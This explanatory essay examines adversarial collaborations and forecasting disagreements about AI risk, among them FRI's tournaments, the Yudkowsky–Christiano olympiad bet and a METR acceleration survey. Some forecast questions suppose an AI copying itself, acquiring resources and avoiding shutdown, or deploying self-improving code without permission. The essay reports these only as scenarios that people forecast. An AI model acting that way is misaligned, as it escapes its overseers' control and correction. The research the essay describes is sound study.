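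They also had to say where in Killingsworth's data the levelling-off should appear. Kahneman and Deaton had placed it at or below $90,000, or about $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so the three looked for a bend at $100,000. They then compared people of the same happiness rank across income bands. At the 15th percentile, where people are less happy than 85% of those on similar incomes, the slope of happiness against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, and the latter was too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, it became steeper above $100,000, which none of them had predicted. The two bends partly cancel in the average, which helps explain why Killingsworth's original line looked straight.

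The paper also identifies a mistake on each side. At high incomes, people gave 89% of the possible positive answers in the Gallup survey, so its questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish degrees of happiness among the rest. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness and called it happiness. Killingsworth had plotted averages without checking whether the distribution of happiness changed shape as income rose.

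The effects are small. Median happiness is only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Deaton took no part, so only one of the two researchers who originally proposed that happiness levels off has accepted the new account. That account also relies on Killingsworth's existing data, without a new sample to confirm the bend. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a later study of 33 European countries, also links the two and suggests that poor measurement may partly explain earlier weak findings, but it doesn't test for a bend among the unhappy.

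### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium attempted something much larger, a comparison of two leading theories of how brain activity gives rise to experience. Lucia Melloni and like-minded scientists began planning it in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is the capacity of a network to influence itself as a unified whole, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst of activity called *ignition*, in which the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) is central.

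Stanislas Dehaene, a founder of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, leading proponents of integrated information theory, helped develop the predictions. They also co-wrote *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two years before the final paper. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data to keep the theorists' hopes from influencing the results. They used a third of the brain-scanning data to tune their methods and kept the rest for the test.

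*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up characters, each on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the brain in 34 patients with epilepsy. The consortium had agreed what would count as a failure for each prediction.

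| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Expected the back of the brain, and the information was there | Expected the prefrontal cortex, which held the category of a picture but not its identity, and its orientation at most weakly |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Expected activity for as long as the picture lasted, which appeared for category but not orientation | Expected a burst when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but only the first occurred |
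| Which areas synchronise? | Expected lasting synchrony at the back, but it was brief | Expected brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, which the registered measure missed and an exploratory one detected |

The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. In the registered analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same methods detected such pairs in visual areas, and prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, though the evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

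The consortium gave no verdict. The discussion in its paper has three parts, one from the neutral researchers and one from each camp. Proponents of integrated information theory counted two of their three predictions as confirmed and thought the third had quite possibly failed because the electrodes were sparse. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. The project was meant to avoid feuding, but in 2023, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Testing has continued, and in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), again including Koch and Tononi, plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

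### Why only one of them ended in agreement

Cogitate was the more rigorous of the two projects, with new data, far stricter controls and failure criteria fixed in advance. In the income project, Killingsworth and two colleagues reanalysed an old dataset. But they were arguing about the shape of one curve, and had agreed before they started that both original findings were valid. They only needed an explanation that fitted both, and they admit they were lucky that the data happened to support one.

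The theories of consciousness are harder to refute because each has a mathematical or computational core and a separate proposal about where in the brain it operates. The experiment could test only the proposals about the brain. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can respond to an unfavorable result by changing the proposed location and keeping the core.

An invented example shows how much this protects a theory. Suppose a theorist is 90% sure of the workspace theory, and the second burst has a 95% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the burst doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 1/16, and the theorist's confidence should fall to 36%. Now suppose the theorist is only 60% sure that the theory has the anatomy right, and gives the burst a 20% chance if the anatomy is wrong. The ratio rises to about 0.44, and the theorist's confidence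 falls only to 80%. This smaller change is reasonable, but it makes the test much weaker than it looked. An arbiter can expose the problem early by asking both sides how confident they are in the link between the theory and the prediction.

Cogitate also had no rule for combining its results. The consortium had set criteria for each prediction and given some predictions more weight than others, but it hadn't specified what to conclude if a theory passed one test and failed another, or if three recording methods gave conflicting results. Ferrante and colleagues now call for a quantitative framework to combine such evidence. The income dispute needed no such rule because it depended on the slopes on either side of one threshold.

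### Whose minds should change?

Kahneman took part in several of these projects and came away pessimistic about converting anyone. The epigraph to *Adversarial Collaboration*, his lecture for the website Edge, is "People don't change their minds." If that is right, a camp might wonder why it should spend years on a joint study.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). The researchers contacted 87 participants in 18 projects and heard back from 29, who represented 13 of the projects. About 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers coded as complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

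Even these figures may be too favorable, because they come from people's own accounts of events, some of them decades old, and no one who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory would fail may also decline to take part. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents refuse.

Defenders of the method reply that changing minds is the wrong standard. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed after their project, but they thought a collaboration should be judged by whether it produced surprising results and new hypotheses. Their own did well by that standard, because an argument about whether people misread "and" became one about why an extra question changes the answer. One arbiter in the survey said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that no result so far had justified doing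 so, since both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated.

A joint study may also be more useful to readers than to its authors. Readers with no reputation at stake learn which results each side said would count against it, and can see whether either side has changed its position since. Ferrante and colleagues leave the judgement to their readers for this reason. This argument is plausible, especially when the readers are officials who have to act before the experts agree, but it is largely untested. Isch and colleagues surveyed only the participants, so their study can't show whether anyone else was persuaded.

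Eighteen of the 29 said they would be eager to repeat the experience and nine would do so under the right conditions, although most had found it harder than an ordinary project. Several had also become more sceptical of their own field after seeing how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support a conclusion.

### Finding the question worth testing

All of these projects began with predictions or findings that already conflicted. But people who disagree about AI often can't say which observation they disagree about, so they have to find the crux first.

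*Double crux* is a conversation technique for two people that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit, developed for its workshops. Each person lists beliefs that would change their mind about the main question if they turned out to be false. The two then look for a claim on both lists that one of them believes and the other rejects. Suppose a believer in a software intelligence explosion would give up the idea if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, and a sceptic would accept it if they didn't. They can then discuss how large the experiments need to be instead of debating explosions. If that question is still too vague to check, they repeat the process and might reach a narrower one, such as whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

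Both people's views must depend on a double crux, which is a stricter requirement than a positive VOD. The arrival of AGI was a convergent crux for FRI's Alice and Bob, but only Bob's forecast of doom depended on it, so it is not a double crux. Double crux also works poorly for someone whose view rests on many independent reasons, since no single answer would overturn it.

Conditional trees use events that would change a person's probability estimate, even if they wouldn't change the person's mind. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked each interviewee for an event that would noticeably shift their forecast of the final outcome, how likely the event was, and what their forecast would be if it happened and if it didn't. They then asked the interviewee to imagine one of those futures and answer the same questions again, which built up a tree of events leading to the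 outcome. Finally, they rewrote the events as precise forecasting questions and scored them by value of information (VOI).

For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion by 2035 at 20%. The forecaster sees a 40% chance that some company's pace of progress will have doubled by 2028, and would go to 35% if it had and 10% if it hadn't. If it has doubled, the next question might be whether the pace keeps rising while the company's stock of chips stays the same. The forecaster gives that a 30% chance, and would go to 70% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. By the VOI formula, this second question is worth about two and a half times as much as the first, provided the first has come out "yes". If the pace hasn't doubled, the second question might be worth very little, and the forecaster would look for a different one. An ordinary list of questions doesn't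 show how a question's value depends on earlier events.

FRI tried the method on the risk of human extinction from AI and compared the resulting questions with popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms. The questions from the trees were on average about nine times as informative, as measured by VOI. This is a large gain for a few hours of structured interviewing, and it suggests that the questions people find most interesting to forecast would often do little to change a forecast. But VOI measures expected information, and how much forecasters actually learn will become clear only as the questions resolve.

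## Did forecasters who disagreed about AI risk come closer together?

FRI became interested in cruxes after a tournament that was meant to bring people's views closer together but mostly didn't. From June to October 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Some were specialists in these threats, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments.

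Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, moved to teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI gave them incentives to persuade each other, so anyone with a strong argument that the risk was high or low had a reason to write it down.

The forecasters' disagreement about AI risk changed very little over four months. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about every threat, but the gap was by far the widest for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do over the next few years. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but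 not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Critics thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI causing human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, hadn't noticed anyone with real expertise in machine learning. If they were right, better experts and more time should bring the groups closer.

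### Eight weeks of organised argument

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. They had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. It chose people on both sides for being collaborative as well as for disagreeing, so the results may overstate what ordinary opponents would manage.

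The two camps debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Both camps argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

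| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics showed no clear overall shift, since their median forecast rose while their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a quarter on the measure of disagreement that underlies VOD, and roughly nine-tenths of that reduction came from the concerned group.

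Much of that movement had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried, including the one who moved furthest (from 60% to 30%), cited this response or future regulation. A fourth had learned that early humans drove related species extinct less often than the participant had thought. The fifth partly credited the forum discussions, but had only shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves some people alive. The sixth gave no reason.

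Isch and colleagues surveyed participants in other adversarial collaborations, and about a third of respondents said that someone's beliefs had shifted. The AI forecasters look open-minded by that loose standard, because 15 of the 22 changed their forecast for a reason other than a typing error, but only 11 moved towards the other camp.

The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When FRI asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

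### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was the critics' suggestion that the camps had engaged too little or misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would need many separate things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for extinction risk is theory without examples. Concerned participants gave much the same list for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could also explain why it might be hard to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend (the problem of *alignment*), and why competition might make companies careless.

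The researchers call this moderate evidence against the critics in one part of their report and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because it is easier to list an argument than to see why an intelligent person finds it convincing, and the researchers concede that this deeper understanding may take longer. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people in both camps thought the other side had misunderstood them. Still, the simplest version of the criticism looks wrong, because the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points after they had read the material, questioned the experts and spent two full working weeks on the subject.

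The researchers seem to have grown less hopeful about the method. Their 2024 report had "potential and pitfalls" in its subtitle. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the article that followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, has a subtitle that refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", according to Wharton's faculty page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*.

### Would events before 2030 settle it?

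Perhaps the camps disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, and would agree once they knew what had happened. To test this explanation, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into questions. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

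The best convergent crux was whether the AI evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

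Even so, the question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both names are pseudonyms). If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to just 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, narrowing it to about 19 points. The question counts as convergent because a "no" is more likely. So the camps would converge mainly because the concerned side slowly became less worried as years passed without anything alarming happening.

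The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Several would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. One would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI able to do all this, and willing to show it to its testers, was probably on our side.

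The camps were generally uncertain about different things. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment. They gave a 5% chance to a widely accepted solution in principle by 2030, and their estimate of the risk would have fallen from 25% to 2% if it came. The sceptics also gave it 5%, but their median estimate wouldn't have changed. They were more interested in whether weapons that could kill everyone were coming, and whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative. Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. One of them asked whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, which people often treat as a sign that AI is transforming the world.

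### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether by 2030 the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would have lowered their own estimate to 6% if it happened.

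Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that a change in those researchers' views would make no difference to them. One explained that the researchers think so differently that their changing their minds would be no reason to follow. The question was therefore the strongest divergent crux in the study, expected to widen a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. Concerned participants were a little more willing to learn from the other side's experts, but they also trusted their own far more.

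Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity. If people whose judgement you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. That is sensible, but their worry makes a poor crux because it doesn't specify what they would have seen. Trust also matters when designing a test of self-acceleration, since one camp may give almost no weight to a verdict from a panel drawn from the other.

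### The questions about AI improving AI

A few of the questions were closely related to AI accelerating its own progress. The last column shows how much each was expected to change the median pair's disagreement about catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | Falls by 1.4% |
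| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | Falls by 1.6% |
| An AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | Rises by 1.0% |
| An AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Rises by 1.6% |

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. Both camps thought AI was unlikely to solve any of them by 2030, but the median sceptic also said that a solution would leave the risk at about 0.1%. A solution would therefore surprise both camps without bearing on their disagreement.

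The same observations could still be useful in a dispute about acceleration, despite these low scores. FRI scored every question by what people would learn from it about extinction, and acceleration is at most one step on the way there. The sceptic in the earlier example gives self-acceleration a 5% chance and would go to 51% after one good test. Suppose this person puts the risk of extinction at 0.3% if AI progress is self-accelerating and 0.1% if it isn't. The test would greatly change their view of acceleration but only raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.11% to 0.20%. We can therefore learn little from the study about whether people can agree on acceleration itself, which METR asked forecasters about directly in a later pilot.

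One of FRI's longer-term questions suggests a difficulty that would carry over to questions about AI accelerating its own progress. It asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the two camps' ranges didn't overlap. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four wouldn't have changed. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The question was highly informative for the concerned group, but its answer was expected to push the camps apart.

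### How far to trust the forecasts

Two of the study's results cast doubt on people's forecasts of how they would react. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had an hour, which was below their starting estimate. What had looked like one of the worst possible signs became mildly good news, perhaps because early disasters might scare governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

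Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much. Then governments began paying attention to AI, and several of these participants lowered their forecasts and gave that as the reason. Government attention isn't quite the same as the policies they were asked about, so they didn't clearly contradict themselves, but this suggests that people may be poor judges of what will change their forecasts.

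With only eleven people in each camp, chance also affects which questions rank highest. The researchers resampled their participants many times to see how stable the rankings were. The concerned group's top few questions kept their ranks fairly well. Among the sceptics, the superforecaster question ranked above each alternative in roughly three-quarters of the samples, and the order of most questions further down was close to random. The METR question led in an impressive 49 of the 121 pairs, but those pairs are far from independent because they are made from the same 22 people.

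### Decades or centuries

There is better evidence for a third explanation, that the camps disagree about the more distant future. Both expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, with the median sceptic putting the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

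The camps were much closer on the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group put that chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger to come before 2100, giving 35% for that period and 3% for the following century. The sceptics' medians rose with time, from 7.6% before 2100 to 12% for the next century and 20% for the eight centuries after that.

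I wouldn't call this agreement, because two people who expect the same disaster four centuries apart will want very different things from governments today. Still, many of the sceptics were more concerned than the caricature of them suggests. They thought their own figures were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk is a high risk.

Part of the gap between 2045 and 2450 comes from a dispute about whether AI will accelerate its own progress. Concerned participants argued that once AI matches human researchers, it will do AI research faster and more cheaply than they do, so far more capable systems will soon follow. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected slow progress in robotics and a shortage of useful training data. They gave a 20% chance that society would build powerful AI and then not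 use it widely, because of cost or by choice, while the concerned group gave 4%. A good measurement of the feedback loop would provide direct evidence on the concerned group's argument, but it would not address the sceptics' points about robotics and deployment.

### Which outcome needs explaining?

The last explanation was that the camps reason differently about the world in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be gone within a lifetime. The concerned group thought the same of the claim that people will go on living safely alongside AI much cleverer than they are.

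One concerned participant called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose there are five independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. Someone with the default-success view, who thinks humanity dies out only if all five go wrong, gets a risk of about 3%, while someone with the default-failure view, who thinks humanity survives only if all five go right, gets about 97%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and a new fact about one of the steps won't settle how the problem should be set up.

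This explanation fits what participants wrote and their distrust of each other's experts, but FRI didn't test it separately. It comes from reading the discussions and, to some extent, from the weakness of the other explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why some people trust theoretical arguments with many steps while others trust historical patterns, but they suggest training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

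The organisers of the 2022 tournament have suggested a less flattering explanation: people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to score them. Forecasters risk embarrassment if they are wrong about next year, but not if they are wrong about 2100. This would explain why the most worried participants were extreme only about the distant future, though so would a sincere belief that the danger is a few decades away. If the organisers are right, disputes about acceleration should be easier to settle, because many of the relevant forecasts can be scored within a year or two.

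### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. FRI found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated AI progress. For instance, specialists had predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in 2030, and superforecasters had predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

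These results give little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's, because the groups' overall scores were nearly equal. Faster progress than expected does leave less time to prepare, which may seem to support the people who were worried, and the superforecasters were about twice as far off as the experts on the Olympiad. But the groups had often made similar short-term predictions, so many of the results had likelihood ratios close to 1. Such results can show that both groups were wrong without showing which was more wrong about AI risk.

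Most of the 2023 questions won't resolve until 2030. They may be more useful, since the camps gave very different probabilities for some of them, such as 25% and 1% for the METR question. But someone who accurately forecasts AI's abilities in 2030 may still be wrong about how people will handle them seventy years later.

### A case where forecasts did converge

A later exercise on biological risk went better. It concerned a trial of how much AI helps people in a wet laboratory, where they handle chemicals and living material. Before the results were in, forecasters stated how the trial would change their estimates of the risk. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

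A trial like this can do more than FRI's cruxes did to bring forecasters together if their disagreement is about its result. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both put the risk of some biological disaster at 5% if AI gives novices real help in the laboratory, and at 1% if it doesn't. One thinks there is a 70% chance that it helps, so his overall estimate is 3.8%. The other thinks the chance is 10%, so hers is 1.4%. After the trial, both will move to 5% if AI helps and to 1% if it doesn't. In FRI's 2023 study, most of the disagreement was about things other than the METR question, so the camps would have stayed far apart after either answer, with medians of 25% and 1% after a "yes" and about 23% and 0.1% after a "no".

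It also helped that the forecasters got their answer while they still remembered what they had said, and that anyone could compare what they did with what they had promised. Nobody can yet make that comparison for most of the 2023 forecasts.

But we can't attribute all of the convergence to the trial, because the forecasters also saw one another's numbers, and people often move towards the group for that reason alone. In the 2023 project, one sceptic doubled a forecast only because most other people's were higher, citing "Wisdom of the crowds". To separate the two effects, researchers could show forecasters the trial's result first, record their new estimates, and only then reveal everyone else's.

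## What have the two camps said they expect to see?

FRI's biological forecasters disagreed about a trial, saw its result soon afterwards and moved closer to agreement. Disputes about self-acceleration could narrow similarly if believers and sceptics gave different probabilities to something measurable within a year or two. Several people have tried to find predictions that divide the two camps in this way, and it has been harder than they expected.

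### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two veteran researchers on AI risk, argued about how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive. Their written exchange began with Yudkowsky's live comments on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with heavy investment and fast economic growth before AI became overwhelmingly capable. Yudkowsky thought the path would be much harder to predict.

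Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after the main danger had passed. He was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

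They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, a likelihood ratio of 2, or about 3 decibans. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally would put 67% on Yudkowsky's after a gold, or 52% on Christiano's without one.

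Even this ratio overstates how much observers should shift their trust, because it compares forecasts from two people who hadn't thought about the olympiad for long. A commenter suggested a shift of about 5% rather than a factor of two, and Christiano largely agreed. Luck also mattered, because a set of problems that happened to suit machines could let an AI win gold in any of the four years. That is why Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

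Unusually, Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of a "hard" (very abrupt) takeoff would rise from about 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from perhaps 25% to 40%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2, roughly in line with the odds of the bet. By the same arithmetic, four years without a gold should have lowered his estimate of a hard takeoff only to about 28%.

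*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, records that OpenAI's experimental model won gold in July 2025 under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. There was some confusion over the bet's deadline because both men had at times talked about "the end of 2025". In a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that the outcome depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to yes, and according to a commenter on the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

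Christiano should then have put a hard takeoff at about even odds, based on what he had said in advance. His public views did become much more alarming. In November 2026 he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But so much else had happened by then that the olympiad can't explain much of the change.

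The bet did little to settle the original argument. Christiano had warned that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on whether progress is continuous where many people are competing. He thought other questions would have been better tests, but the two couldn't find one they disagreed on. When the result came in, one reader commented that they had lost track of which models of the world had led the two to disagree.

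### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters directly about acceleration. The experts had experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress, but only one had a doctorate in computer science.

The main question was whether *effective compute* would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is the computing power used, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, represents a fourfold increase. Fitting six years of growth into two means cubing the annual growth factor. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow 64-fold a year.

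METR defines the increase between two models by how much more compute the earlier model's developers would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms they had at the time. The definition allows those developers about three months to adapt to the larger scale. Very different models are hard to compare on any single benchmark, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether they performed equally well by considering their economic value.

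| Condition | Experts' median for a threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical than the experts |

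The month-long projects seem to be the sort of crux FRI was looking for, since a success would shrink the gap between the medians from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all of the movement comes from the superforecasters, whose shift from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' ratio is barely above 1. They may already have expected AI to succeed, or they may have thought success would be weak evidence about the pace of progress, and their median doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

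The gap also closes only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 20% chance and reasoned consistently from the medians. A failure would then leave the experts at 19.9% and lower the superforecasters to 5.5%, widening the gap to more than 14 points. Averaged over success and failure, the gap would stay at 12 points, as it must when both groups give success the same probability.

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks that take people about a day, had the opposite problem, because many forecasters in both groups thought AI would beat the human scores by 2027 anyway. If someone gives that a 90% chance when a threefold acceleration is coming and 80% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another expected developers to train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, so a high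 score wouldn't reflect broad skill. A third thought the tasks lacked the novelty and open-ended planning that real research requires.

The panel's verdict would separate the groups further because it would move the experts a long way and some superforecasters hardly at all. The verdict implies the acceleration only if the panel is right that AI can replace researchers and replacing them makes progress three times as fast. A superforecaster could doubt either condition. A panel of AI experts may meet the same distrust as the alignment researchers in FRI's earlier study. Even a superforecaster who trusts the panel might expect a shortage of compute to hold back the automated researchers.

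The question also didn't specify what had to cause the acceleration. Effective compute includes spending on chips, so a company could in principle triple the pace by buying enough of them, with no help from AI. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that the most likely source of rapid acceleration was improvement in *post-training* (further training after a model has learned from its initial mass of data). A yes would therefore suggest that methods had improved, but people rather than AI might have discovered the improvements.

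The two groups still disagreed sharply about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions and the experts had started much higher. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

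These are medians of eight and ten people, some of whose forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR found signs that participants had read the definitions differently. The 20.5% and 18% could easily have come out several points apart with a different handful of forecasters. The pilot's more robust lesson is that a month-long, open-ended project is a better test than a day-long task with a fixed score, because forecasters already expected success on the day-long task.

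### Looking for a disagreement and not finding one

At the CSET workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking, without the survey, for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended, as did Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They were "all quite surprised when the effort failed".

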